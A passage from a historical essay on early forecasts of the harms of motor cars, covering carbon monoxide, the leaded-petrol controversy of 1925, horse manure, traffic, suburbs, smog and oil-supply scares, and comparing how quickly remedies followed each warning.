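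Henderson and Haggard also measured the air in streets and garages. According to figures Henderson gave in 1925, streets in New York had about 1 part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and garages had 8 to 12. By their rule, a mechanic in a garage with 10 parts would reach the tunnel limit in 18 minutes and be in danger after an hour and a half. Even the street figure is about eleven times the present American limit for an eight-hour average.

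Henderson proposed running exhaust pipes to the tops of cars, buses and lorries so that the hot gas would rise away from people. Many lorries later had such pipes, but cars did not. In 1926 the Evening Post wrote that people in the street were at little risk of serious harm because dogs would die first, like canaries in a mine. It reasoned that the gas tends to sink, but carbon monoxide is slightly lighter than air.

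Street air got much less attention than the tunnel. Carmakers did not begin fitting most new American cars with catalytic converters, which cut carbon monoxide and smog-forming gases, until 1975. Joshua Mott and colleagues found in 2002 that the American death rate from accidental poisoning by vehicle exhaust had since fallen by about four-fifths.

### Why engines knocked

By 1925 Henderson was using his carbon monoxide measurements to estimate how much lead people would breathe if refiners added it to petrol.

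In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of each gallon, but with the petrol of the 1920s it also caused knock, in which part of the mixture burned too suddenly, made a hammering noise and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, told a conference in 1925 that this abnormal burning was 60 or 70 times as fast as normal. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records his estimate that cars used about 5% of the energy in petrol, and that a fuel without knock would let engineers raise efficiency by at least half.

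Kettering's team had looked for a cure for years. Iodine worked at 3% of the fuel and aniline at 2%, but neither was available in large enough quantities. In December 1921 Kettering's colleague Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid that dissolves in petrol, worked at about one-thirteenth of 1%, or three cubic centimetres per gallon. The lead left deposits on the spark plugs, so the chemists added a bromine compound that carried the lead out of the engine and into the exhaust.

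Leaded petrol had alternatives. Kettering said that engines could run at high compression without knocking on alcohols and on aromatic fuels such as benzol, a coal product that is mostly benzene. Frank Howard of Standard Oil of New Jersey said that in 1923 benzol blends made up 70% of petrol sales in Baltimore. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Kovarik (1994) argues that General Motors chose lead over other workable options. In the later *Ethyl lead gas history*, he accuses executives of falsely claiming that there were no alternatives.

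Supplying enough benzol would have been a problem. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, and adding 40% benzol to all of it would have taken nearly 5 billion gallons. Benzol was also poisonous, as Howard pointed out, and doctors later found that benzene causes leukaemia. Alcohol was safer to breathe but cost more and needed a new supply chain. Tetraethyl lead was cheap, and General Motors could control it with patents. Lead was therefore the easiest remedy for the companies, though not the only one.

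### The deaths of 1923 and 1924

Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, on 1 February 1923. At first, garages added the lead from small bottles or with a hand pump. A man in West Virginia wrote to Henderson that he had filled such bottles with his arms in the liquid up to the elbows before anyone told him it was dangerous.

Concentrated tetraethyl lead passes through the skin and lungs and affects the brain. Midgley called it "treacherous" because the usual signs of lead poisoning, which his company had watched for in workers, appeared only after a man was seriously ill. Two men died at the Dayton mixing plant, and about 60 workers there had symptoms. Others died at du Pont's chemical works in New Jersey. In October 1924, five men at Standard Oil's experimental plant, also in New Jersey, became delirious and died within days, and newspapers began writing about "looney gas".

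Henderson put the total at 11 to 15 deaths by May 1925. Du Pont's manager said the company had corrected its mistakes and could now make the product safely. At Dayton, however, 18 of about 100 workers had shown possible symptoms since the previous August, despite gas masks and better ventilation.

These deaths involved the concentrated liquid. Motorists handled petrol that contained one part of this liquid in 1,300. Most of the lead that reached the public would be dust from exhausts, so a company could make its factory safe without making the streets safe. William Mansfield Clark, a chemist in the Public Health Service, had warned a superior about this dust in October 1922, before the fuel went on sale.

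In a February letter from Yale University (1925), Henderson urged the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, to appoint a commission as soon as possible, because New York's health council had just in effect approved leaded petrol. In April he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, suspended sales on 5 May.

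### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming brought together doctors, chemists, company officials and trade unionists in Washington for one day. He reminded them that no federal law let him ban a harmful fuel.

Henderson used the level of carbon monoxide in street air to estimate how much lead the public would breathe in. Exhaust contained about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. If the air contained 1 part carbon monoxide in 10,000, a person breathing it for ten hours would take in about half a milligram of lead. He quoted an authority who thought 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning over time. Garage workers would breathe in several times as much lead as people in the street, and many Americans already had lead in their bodies from paint or printing type.

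Henderson's figure of half a milligram in ten hours implies about 110 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. In the 1960s, the air in large American cities usually contained a few micrograms, and more beside busy roads. Henderson overestimated how much lead most people would breathe, perhaps by more than ten times. His figure counted all the lead in the petrol, though he said the dose would be smaller if some of it stuck in the silencer. He also expected lead dust to hang in the air while carbon monoxide quickly dispersed, but much of the dust soon fell to the ground. But he also overestimated how much lead it took to do harm, so the mistakes partly cancelled out.

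Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, stressed that lead poisoning was slow and cumulative, with symptoms that were easy to miss. She knew of no lead industry that anyone had made entirely safe, even in factories with doctors and conscientious employers. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She recalled that a solvent in wing varnish had made British aircraft workers ill during the war. After 12 deaths, chemists found a substitute, even though Britain desperately needed planes. She could not believe that lead was the only cure for knock.

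Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that if lead were added to all the petrol Americans would soon burn, 50,000 tons of lead would be scattered over the country each year. A Pennsylvania health official thought there was little to worry about because street cleaners would wash the lead into the rivers. Aub's arithmetic was sound, and by about 1970 the actual amount had passed 200,000 tons a year.

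Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati doctor who worked with the Ethyl company, replied with the only data on people who had used the fuel. He had examined 30 men, most of whom had been exposed for about two years, and found no signs of lead poisoning. He had lead measurements for only ten of them, whose urine and faeces contained about as much lead as those of ten unexposed men from Columbus, Ohio.

Aub and the Harvard dean David Edsall objected that normal people excrete almost no lead, so something must have gone wrong with Kehoe's comparison group. Kehoe admitted that in his animal tests, the untreated guinea pigs had about as much lead as the treated ones, because dust from returned cans of tetraethyl lead had got into the room. Henderson saw this as an example of how lead would spread. Kehoe answered that the cans had held the concentrated liquid, which the company no longer sold to garages.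 Later tests did support his finding in people, because they found lead in almost everyone.

Kettering had presented leaded petrol as a way to save oil. Howard called it an "apparent gift of God" that might increase the distance a car could travel on a gallon by 50 or even 100%. He said it had a perfect record in ordinary use and that giving it up out of fear would be a blunder. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a trade union research group, answered that it was no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed.

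### Who had to prove what

Much of the argument was about what to do while nobody knew how dangerous the fuel was. Howard wanted to continue unless someone proved it harmful, and Kehoe promised that the company would stop at once if anyone demonstrated an actual danger to the public. Aub thought someone should first prove that lead from exhausts was not poisonous. The doctor who had treated the Standard Oil workers and the delegate from the American Federation of Labor agreed with Aub.

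Each rule has a serious flaw. A slow poison may take decades to cause an illness that doctors can trace to it, so under Howard's rule everybody would breathe the lead before anyone could show that it was harmful. Under Aub's rule, a company might never be able to sell a new fuel, since no study can prove that a substance is harmless to everyone for ever. The Pennsylvania official added that nobody could study a product's effects until people were using it.

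At the meeting, Henderson and Haven Emerson, a professor at Columbia University, answered this last point by saying that researchers could supply leaded petrol to some garages without selling it to the whole country. Hamilton's question about substitutes also mattered, because if another fuel could do the same job, wrongly banning lead would mean some expense and inconvenience, while wrongly allowing it could poison millions of people. Howard's case was stronger if there was no substitute and oil was about to run out, as many experts then feared.

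Henderson said that if petrol were a food, the government would already have legal power over it. As a permanent solution, he asked for a law to let health officials investigate and supervise other products too. He told the conference that when the companies approached him in 1922, he had offered to investigate leaded petrol on condition that he could work freely, but they had dropped the idea. A company official replied that the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University had done studies at the company's request.

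The first draft of the resolution asked for sales to stop until a committee had reported. Company officials objected to being ordered to stop sales that they had already suspended voluntarily. The delegates instead praised the suspension as wise and asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to report by 1 January if possible. They also wanted the study publicly funded and its results presented at another public conference.

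### The study of 252 men

The experts, who included Edsall, decided that the crucial evidence would have to come from people who had used leaded petrol in ordinary conditions (Surgeon General's committee, 1926). Parts of Ohio had used it for years and still had some in stock. J. P. Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, did most of the fieldwork there in the autumn of 1925 and gave the committee his results in December.

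Leake divided 252 men into five groups. He compared drivers for the city of Dayton, who used ordinary petrol, with company drivers who had used leaded petrol since July 1923. He made the same comparison among men who worked in garages or handled petrol. He also examined factory workers who breathed lead dust, to check that his methods could detect heavy exposure.

One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number. The other doctors, who didn't know which group a man belonged to, examined him, tested the strength of his forearms, and collected blood and faeces. Laboratories in Washington measured the lead in the faeces and counted stippled, or speckled, red blood cells, which can be a sign of lead exposure.

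| Group | Men | Over 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash | Over 0.3 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 35% | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 34% | 2% |
| Garage and petrol workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 47% | 6% |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 71% | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 98% | 83% |

The two groups of drivers had practically the same levels of stippling and lead. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had more lead than those who didn't. With so few men, chance could just about explain the difference, but the committee thought the fuel was probably responsible, because the more heavily exposed half of the group had more lead than the other half. None of the drivers or garage workers had clear symptoms of lead poisoning.

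On 17 January 1926 the committee told Cumming that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the states controlled the fuel properly. It also warned that its study was small and short, that wider use might create new dangers, and that even the slight storage of lead in the men it had studied might eventually cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said that the investigation must not lapse and urged Cumming to ask Congress to fund it. The Public Health Service published the full report that June as *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926).

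### What the study could not detect

The study was good at detecting the kind of poisoning doctors saw in factories, but it had little chance of finding the slower effect on the whole public that Henderson and Hamilton feared.

The men had been exposed for about two years, but bones store lead for decades. All were adults fit enough to work. The study included no children, who absorb a larger share of the lead they swallow and whose brains are still developing. Leaded petrol had made up less than 2% of American petrol sales before the suspension, so the men had not lived in cities where almost every car gave off lead.

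The sample was too small to detect rare effects. If none of 134 exposed men shows clear poisoning, the true rate could still be about 2%. Two percent of the 117 million Americans in 1926 would be more than 2 million people, although most of the public had less contact with petrol than these men did.

Common but mild effects would have been even harder to find. Later researchers estimated that lead had lowered the average American's IQ by 2.6 points. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, Leake would have needed intelligence tests and about 500 people in each group. Detecting an effect on heart disease would have required thousands of people and many years. The committee was right that it had found no grounds for a ban, but the study gave almost no information about long-term safety.

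Sales of leaded petrol resumed in 1926. The Public Health Service proposed rules for the states to adopt (*Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*), but it never carried out the long-term study that the committee had urged. For about forty years, most American research on the subject came from Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which the lead and motor industries largely funded. Kehoe kept finding lead in people with no unusual exposure, and concluded that it was a natural part of the body and was harmless below a fairly high level.

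### Clair Patterson and the phase-out

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged this view in 1965. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, he had found that lead from the modern world contaminated almost everything he tested. He calculated that the average American carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead, whereas Kehoe had treated typical levels as natural. Patterson and his colleagues later measured lead in old layers of Greenland ice and showed that pollution had risen steeply in the twentieth century.

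Carmakers had a separate reason to give up lead, which ruins catalytic converters. From the mid-1970s most new American cars needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in leaded petrol, and the Ethyl company sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm, in effect rejecting the rule that Howard proposed in 1925.

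Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the use of lead in petrol. The timing was strong evidence that petrol was a main source, although manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and old paint remained a danger. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Britain ended general sales in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small planes still used leaded fuel.

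### How much harm it did

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood, a level that prompted concern in 2015. They put the total loss from lead at 824 million IQ points. People born in the late 1960s lost the most, nearly 6 points each on average.

National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers used the amount of lead in petrol to estimate the exposure of anyone who was a small child before then. They took the effect on IQ from earlier studies of children. Children with more lead in their blood were often also poorer, and if those studies did not fully allow for this, the estimate is too high. The estimate also includes some lead from sources other than petrol.

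Reuben and colleagues used similar methods in 2024 to estimate that lead from petrol had caused 151 million additional cases of mental disorder in the United States by 2015. One person can account for several of these cases. The figure is less certain than the IQ estimate, partly because it relies heavily on a study of about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Lead exposure there was not strongly linked to family income, which makes it easier to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty, but the results may not apply equally well to Americans. The researchers also had to convert a small average change in symptoms into a number of disorders. For both estimates, the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact total.

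Henderson and Hamilton were *accurate* in warning of a slow, widespread poisoning that doctors would struggle to recognise. Henderson also correctly predicted that governments would notice only after almost everyone was using the fuel. Most of the damage came decades later, but their warnings were not *premature*, because sales had already stopped and chemists knew other ways to prevent knock. In their conference speeches, neither mentioned harm to children's intelligence, which became the main concern.

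Howard's forecast of savings did not come true. Leaded petrol did let engineers build more efficient engines, but carmakers used much of the gain to make cars heavier and more powerful. Michael Sivak and Omer Tsimhoni found that American vehicles averaged 14 miles to the gallon in 1923, when leaded petrol went on sale, and 11.9 in 1973.

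## Forecasts of clean streets, free-flowing traffic and new suburbs

From the 1890s, long before Howard praised leaded petrol, promoters predicted that cars would rid cities of manure, noise, runaway horses and traffic jams, and let ordinary workers live in the country. Most of these forecasts can be judged with the same verdicts as the warnings, because promoters usually named a real harm, blamed the horse for it and offered the car as the remedy.

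### New York's horses

New York had about 120,000 horses in 1908, and a city horse produced about 22 pounds of manure a day, according to American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*. That comes to more than 1,300 tons a day. *The Car Culture* (Flink, 2010) also reports 60,000 gallons of urine a day and about 15,000 dead horses a year.

Dried manure blew into people's eyes and lungs, and the flies that bred in it spread typhoid and infant diarrhoea. In 1908 a magazine writer, Harold Bolce, blamed 20,000 deaths a year in New York, more than a quarter of the city's total, on diseases carried in street dust. But dirty water and raw milk also spread typhoid and infant diarrhoea, so Bolce was largely wrong to blame the dust.

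Horses also killed people directly. A reporter for The Horseless Age, an American motor magazine founded in 1895, wrote that "scarcely a day passes" without a runaway horse killing or maiming someone, according to Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That*. The claim was believable in a city like New York, where horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in 1900, according to Morris's *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007). Morris calculates that this death rate per resident was roughly 75% higher than the rate from cars in 2003, but census populations for the whole city give a difference nearer 35%.

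But the cars that replaced the horses were much more dangerous than those of 2003. New York's horses killed about 6 people per 100,000 residents in 1900, while Cincinnati's motor vehicles killed about 26 per 100,000 in 1923. The cities differ, but the gap is large. The death rates per vehicle were closer, so cars killed more people mainly because there were so many of them. Morris gives 16.9 deaths per 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916, and American cars killed 13.6 people per 10,000 vehicles in 1920.

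Enthusiasts were right that horses were dangerous, but cars were a misguided remedy. They expected cars to be safer partly because of their brakes. Flink reports a common belief that a car at 20 mph could stop in less space than a carriage at a moderate trot. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so to match a carriage at 8 mph, the car would have needed brakes more than six times as effective.

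### The manure forecast of 1894

According to a popular story, The Times of London predicted in 1894 that manure would bury every street nine feet deep within about fifty years. Four years later, a ten-day planning conference in New York supposedly gave up on the problem after three days. Morris repeats both claims. An article from the Hoover Institution also quotes the forecast as real, then credits the free market with solving the problem.

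Nobody seems to have found the story's original source. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, traces it to a 2004 article by the historian Stephen Davies, who gave no exact reference. The page reports no sign of panic about manure in 1894 and no minutes showing that the conference failed. The Times has since published an article calling the story fake news, and 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple* now carries a correction. A similar forecast, that manure would reach Manhattan's third-floor windows by 1930, circulates without a named author. Neither story should count against the forecasters of the 1890s.

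New York was removing most of its manure. Feifer's podcast on old fears about technology plays a clip that cites the city's Board of Health. In the early 1890s the city collected over 500 tons a day from the streets and had 62,000 horses in its stables. At 22 pounds each per day, the horses would have produced about 680 tons daily, so the city collected nearly three-quarters of it. Later in the decade George Waring reorganised the street sweepers, and electric trams replaced horse-drawn streetcars.

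Promoters who said cars would get rid of horse manure were right. The number of horses in New York fell from 128,000 in 1910 to 56,000 in 1920, according to the NYC Municipal Archives.

### Quiet streets

In 1899 Scientific American predicted "clean, dustless and odorless" streets where rubber-tyred vehicles would move "swiftly and noiselessly", in a passage that Flink quotes. A newspaper article from that August, reprinted in the State Historical Society of Iowa's *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, said city people would no longer need to go to the country for rest and quiet.

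These writers had good reason to complain about iron wheels and horseshoes on cobblestones. But the newspaper's forecast was mainly about electric vehicles, and most buyers chose petrol cars. The forecast was *misdirected* for petrol cars, because engines, horns and much heavier traffic replaced the old noise. It was *premature* for electric cars, which are now so quiet at low speeds that American and European rules require them to emit a warning sound, though on fast roads the tyres are noisy whatever powers the car.

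### Half the length

Promoters also expected cars to end traffic jams. In June 1895 The Spectator's *Horseless Carriages* argued that removing the horses would halve the size of a vehicle and make it far easier to get along the Strand or Piccadilly. The next year Scientific American proposed taking up the tram tracks, so that motor vehicles could overtake each other instead of queuing on rails. Harper's Weekly made the more cautious claim that the streets could hold "at least half as many more vehicles".

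The argument assumed that the number of trips would stay the same. American Heritage mentions an engineer, Francis Greene, who counted 7,811 horse-drawn vehicles passing the corner of Broadway and Pine Street on a typical day in 1885. Suppose each was 24 feet long with its horse, and a car is 12 feet long:

| | Vehicles a day | Length of each | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-drawn vehicles | 7,811 | 24 feet | 35.5 miles |
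| Cars, same number of trips | 7,811 | 12 feet | 17.8 miles |
| Cars, twice as many trips | 15,622 | 12 feet | 35.5 miles |

The promoters counted the space that cars would save but didn't account for growth in traffic. According to Morris, American traffic more than doubled between 1885 and 1905, when cars were still rare. Even at that rate, traffic would have filled the saved space in about twenty years.

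The saving was also smaller than it looked, because moving vehicles need gaps between them. At 10 mph, a driver who stays a second and a half behind the vehicle in front leaves a gap of 22 feet. Including that gap, a carriage takes up 46 feet of road and a car 34, so a lane can carry about 35% more cars than carriages, not twice as many.

Cars also gave people reasons to travel more. The Spectator calculated that petrol would cost less than a penny a mile, under half the cost of keeping a horse. It predicted that vans would bring produce to London from up to sixty miles away, and that men in Wimbledon or Richmond would share a car to the office instead of taking the train. These vehicles would have added to London's traffic, but The Spectator did not count them when it imagined an open Strand. The 1899 newspaper article also left out the added traffic, even though its fuller text, also published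 by the State Historical Society of Iowa, predicted that every man would have his own car.

People who switched from trams to private cars needed much more road. Forty passengers could fit in one tram about 40 feet long. At two people per car, they would need 20 cars, which take up 680 feet of road at 10 mph, including the gaps between them.

Traffic did move faster at first, according to American Heritage. But when driving gets faster, people make more and longer trips until the road fills again, which economists call induced traffic. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving in American cities rose roughly in proportion to the amount of new interstate highway. By the late 2010s, traffic in central London averaged about 8 mph, the speed The Spectator had given for a small petrol carriage in 1895. The promoters' forecast was *misdirected* because they blamed congestion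 on the length of the horse, when it was caused mostly by the number of trips.

### Wells's motor roads

In *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, the novelist H. G. Wells (1902) doubted that wider streets would cure London's traffic. He warned that each new main road would create "new whirlpools of traffic" where it met the others. He was thinking more of junctions than of extra trips, but he saw that building roads could make congestion worse.

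These are his main forecasts in the first two chapters:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries | Big carriers would run fleets of them, leaving coal and timber to the railways | Mostly right |
| Private cars | They would go 300 miles or more in a day and stop wherever the traveller liked | Right |
| Motor roads | Wide, probably asphalt, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges at junctions | Right about the design, but too early |
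| City streets | Horses would disappear, and moving platforms would carry people at up to 28 mph | Right about horses only |
| Cities | Homes would spread across whole regions | Right |
| Noise and fumes | Engineers would solve both "very speedily" | Wrong |
| Deaths from cars | None mentioned | Wells overlooked them |

Wells expected private bus companies to build the first special roads. He imagined an Englishman reading in 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of them. The first section of the Long Island Motor Parkway, a private toll road with bridges at its crossings, opened in 1908, but it was only about ten miles long, and the finished road reached only about 45. Governments built most of the later motorways.

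Wells's best forecast was about cities, and he based it on travel time. He assumed that few people would spend more than an hour each way getting to work. On foot, this kept homes within about four miles of the centre, an area of 50 square miles. At 30 mph, people could live up to 30 miles away, in an area of more than 2,800 square miles. By 2000, he thought, Londoners might be able to choose almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. He had earlier pictured London's population growing at its old rate and filling gigantic tenements, but he changed his mind after working out what had kept cities compact. He was right that cities would spread, though he expected trains and telephones to contribute as well as cars.

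Wells noticed that London's streets were dangerous. He described a woman glad to reach the far pavement alive, and clerks who could not safely cycle to work because a bicycle might slip sideways in the traffic. But he blamed mud, horses and crowding, and did not ask what faster vehicles would do to people on foot. He imagined the new roads "swarming" with fast vehicles without considering the possibility of traffic jams.

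### Suburbs and dependence on cars

In 1896, The Horseless Age also expected cars to let people move out of crowded cities, which would raise the value of land farther out, according to Greg O. in *Greg O's Garage*. Flink quotes another early writer who pictured workmen gliding home in their own vehicles to little farms twenty or thirty miles away. This writer thought living among meadows would make them healthier, happier and more intelligent. The forecast of suburbs was accurate, but the writer did not foresee that workmen who drove everywhere would walk less.

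In 1902 Outing Magazine predicted that cars would end the loneliness that drove people off farms. Cars did make farms less isolated, but the American farm population still fell from about 32 million in 1910 to under 10 million in 1970. This was largely because machines replaced farm workers, a cause that easing loneliness did not address.

It is unclear who first warned that people would become dependent on cars. In *Middletown* (1929), a study of Muncie, Indiana, Robert and Helen Lynd quoted a mother who would sooner go without food than give up the family car. That shows attachment, but she did not say that the town left her no other way to travel. Lewis Mumford came closer to describing dependence in *The Highway and the City* (1958), when he attacked planners for sacrificing other forms of transport to the car. In 1989 Peter Newman and Jeffrey Kenworthy compared 32 cities in *Cities and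 Automobile Dependence*, which helped make the term "automobile dependence" common. People in the early debates apparently did not foresee this harm. Flink adds that nobody then expected the full cost per person of mass car ownership to exceed that of a system of trams and railways.

### Smog

In July 1943 a haze that stung people's eyes settled over Los Angeles, and some residents suspected a Japanese gas attack. Officials blamed a plant that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber, but the haze returned after the plant temporarily closed.

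Around 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out that sunlight was turning unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides into ozone and other irritants. Much of the pollution came from cars. Carmakers resisted this conclusion, and in 1953 Ford told a county official that exhaust quickly dispersed and was not a problem. California first required exhaust controls on new cars in the 1966 model year. In the 1970s, American Heritage still wrote that car pollution had not yet been "firmly linked to any specific disease".

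People had complained about exhaust since the first cars, and Henderson had measured its carbon monoxide in New York's streets. But people in the early debates missed smog, which forms in the air after exhaust leaves the car. Smog was also much harder to notice when there were few cars.

### Carbon dioxide

In 1896, the year Parliament legalised light locomotives, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. He expected burning coal to cause this warming only very slowly, and he later welcomed the prospect of a milder climate. By 1912 newspapers were reporting that burning coal could affect the climate, according to ThinkProgress' *Headlines back in 1912 warned coal consumption affecting climate*.

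Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued in 1938 that the warming had begun. He used old weather records to estimate that temperatures had risen by about 0.005°C a year over the previous half-century, and thought carbon dioxide could explain more than half of the rise. He too expected the effects to be good. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller gave the oil industry a much clearer warning, which Skeptical Science quotes.

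Early writers had good reason to concentrate on coal. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, which would have released about 107 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, only about 3% of the world's fossil fuel emissions that year. Scientists had identified the cause of global warming, but it did not come up in the early debates about cars.

According to a popular claim, Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, was an exception. ThinkProgress' *100 years ago, Alexander Graham Bell warned us about the ‘greenhouse effect’* (2017) says he wrote in a 1917 paper that burning fossil fuels without restriction "would have a sort of greenhouse effect". Other accounts give different dates. Englander's *100th Anniversary of “Greenhouse Effect”* (2017) also mentions the 1917 paper but says Bell first used the phrase in about 1914. ScienceAlert's *Alexander Graham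 Bell's prediction about the state of the world today* says he speculated about a "hot-house" after his 1917 article in National Geographic.

Alphr's *Alexander Graham Bell warned of man-made climate change 100 years ago* quotes a longer version of the remark without giving a source. In that version, Bell says people would lose some of the sun's heat but might keep some of the Earth's. He seems to have been discussing dirty air in general, and the quotation does not mention carbon dioxide. The remark is best treated as unconfirmed, and even if Bell made it, it was not a prediction about cars.

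### The end of American oil

Bell's 1917 article, as quoted by Alphr, did warn that the world was "within measurable distance of the end of the supply" of coal and oil. He recommended alcohol as a fuel. Most American petrol now contains about 10% alcohol, but mainly as an additive rather than the replacement he had in mind.

Government geologists also worried about the oil supply. Around 1920 David White, chief geologist of the United States Geological Survey, expected American oil production to peak within a few years. In early 1922 the Survey and the country's petroleum geologists published a joint estimate that about 9 billion barrels remained, enough for roughly twenty years at the then-current rate. American companies pumped about 19 billion barrels over the next twenty years, and the country now produces about 5 billion a year.

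The geologists had mainly estimated how much oil drillers could recover from known types of field with the methods of the time. Oil companies then learned to find hidden structures with sound waves, drilled deeper and discovered huge new fields, including East Texas in 1930. Oil is finite, but the prediction that American supplies would last only about twenty years was a *false alarm*. Fear of a shortage may have encouraged exploration, but the country did not prevent one by using less oil.

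The false alarm probably did some harm of its own, because it made Kettering and Howard's case for leaded petrol more persuasive.

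## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The oil scare was unusual among early predictions about cars because the harm never came. Most of the others were at least partly right, but decades often passed before anyone did much about the harm. The last column below shows the years from each warning to the first measure that plausibly reduced the harm.

| Year | Who | Harm named | Verdict | Years to an effective remedy |
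|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1865 | MPs and peers | Engines frightening horses | Temporary hazard | None; horses left the roads |
| 1873 | Henry Bruce | Fast engines where children play | Premature | 62, to the speed limit in towns |
| 1895 | The Spectator | Traffic jams, blamed on the length of horses | Misdirected | None yet |
| 1902 | Reginald Lucas | Untested drivers | Right about the harm, gave no scale | 33, to the driving test (effect unclear) |
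| 1903 | Camperdown's supporters | Speed at blind junctions | Premature | 32, to the speed limit in towns |
| 1903 | A peer citing Rosebery | More danger as cars multiply | Accurate | No single remedy |
| 1903 | Ernest Soares | Drunk drivers | Accurate | 64, to Britain's alcohol limit |
| 1903 | An Irish MP | Poor health, blamed on shaking | Misdirected | None yet |
| 1906 | Farmers and MPs | Dust | Temporary hazard | About 2, to the choice of tar |
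| 1906 | Woodrow Wilson | Socialism, blamed on rich motorists | Misdirected | Not applicable |
| 1921 | Yandell Henderson | Carbon monoxide in tunnels | Accurate | 6, before the tunnel opened |
| 1922 | American geologists | Oil running out in 20 years | False alarm | Not applicable |
| 1923 | Cincinnati petitioners | Speeding cars killing children | Accurate, with a premature remedy | 101, to Europe's speed limiters (effect unknown) |
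| 1924 | Herbert Hoover | Crashes, blamed on a reckless minority | Misdirected | 44, to crash protection |
| 1925 | Henderson and Alice Hamilton | Slow lead poisoning | Accurate | About 50 to the start of the phase-out, 71 to the American ban |
| 1924 | Nobody at Hoover's conference | Injuries from the car's interior | Missed | No warning to count from |

### Why some remedies came quickly

Public bodies controlled the dusty roads and the Hudson tunnel, and tarring the roads and putting fans in the tunnel didn't require drivers to behave differently. The remedies that took more than thirty years all restricted drivers or made companies change what they sold.

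Henderson's warnings make the best comparison, because they came from one scientist within a few years. Engineers designed the tunnel's ventilation before any motorist was at risk. He also measured carbon monoxide in the streets, but most new American cars had no catalytic converter until 1975, fifty years after he gave his figures, and dealing with lead took longer still. His evidence was stronger for the tunnel than for lead, since he could expose volunteers to carbon monoxide for an hour but not to lead for thirty years. The tunnel commissions could also solve the problem by themselves, and the public would have known whom to blame if motorists had suffocated.

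*Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies the European Environment Agency published in 2001, includes two examples that show a similar contrast. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump, and the authorities removed its handle the day after he asked them to. In 1898 the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't decide to ban white asbestos until a century later. Cholera made people ill within hours, while asbestos took decades to do so.

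### Which harms people noticed

People noticed sudden, visible harms first. MPs were arguing about bolting horses and children in the road before Britain had any petrol cars. But nobody in the early debates mentioned smog, and apparently nobody foresaw dependence on cars.

Lead is the main exception, because Henderson and Hamilton foresaw the harm even though it was slow and invisible. Doctors already knew lead poisoning from factories, just as they knew carbon monoxide poisoning from closed garages. Smog was much harder to predict because it forms only after the exhaust has left the car. A harm's familiarity seems to have mattered more than its visibility in whether people foresaw it.

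Injuries inside the car don't fit either explanation. They were sudden, bloody and familiar to surgeons, yet Hoover's committees hardly considered them.

### How many cars there would be

Most people in the early debates forecast far too few deaths, or made no forecast, because they did not expect so many cars. An American in 1904 who expected the number of motor vehicles, and therefore deaths, to triple by 1930 would have underestimated deaths by a factor of about 60. Someone who knew how many vehicles there would be, but assumed that each would stay as deadly as in 1904, would have overestimated deaths by a factor of less than three.

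A few people did predict mass ownership. An 1899 newspaper article predicted that every man would have his own car, and the Saturday Evening Post predicted something similar in 1906. But these writers welcomed the prospect and did not work out how many people the cars would kill. The critics, who worried about deaths, mostly based their arguments on the vehicles they had encountered. The MP who asked in 1877 what a "seeming small beginning" might lead to came closest to combining concern about the danger with foresight about how far cars would spread.

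Forecasting was easier by 1925, because cars were already in use. Joseph Aub used simple arithmetic to estimate how much lead car exhaust would spread over the country, but his estimate was still too low by a factor of four for 1970.

### Wrong causes and old rules

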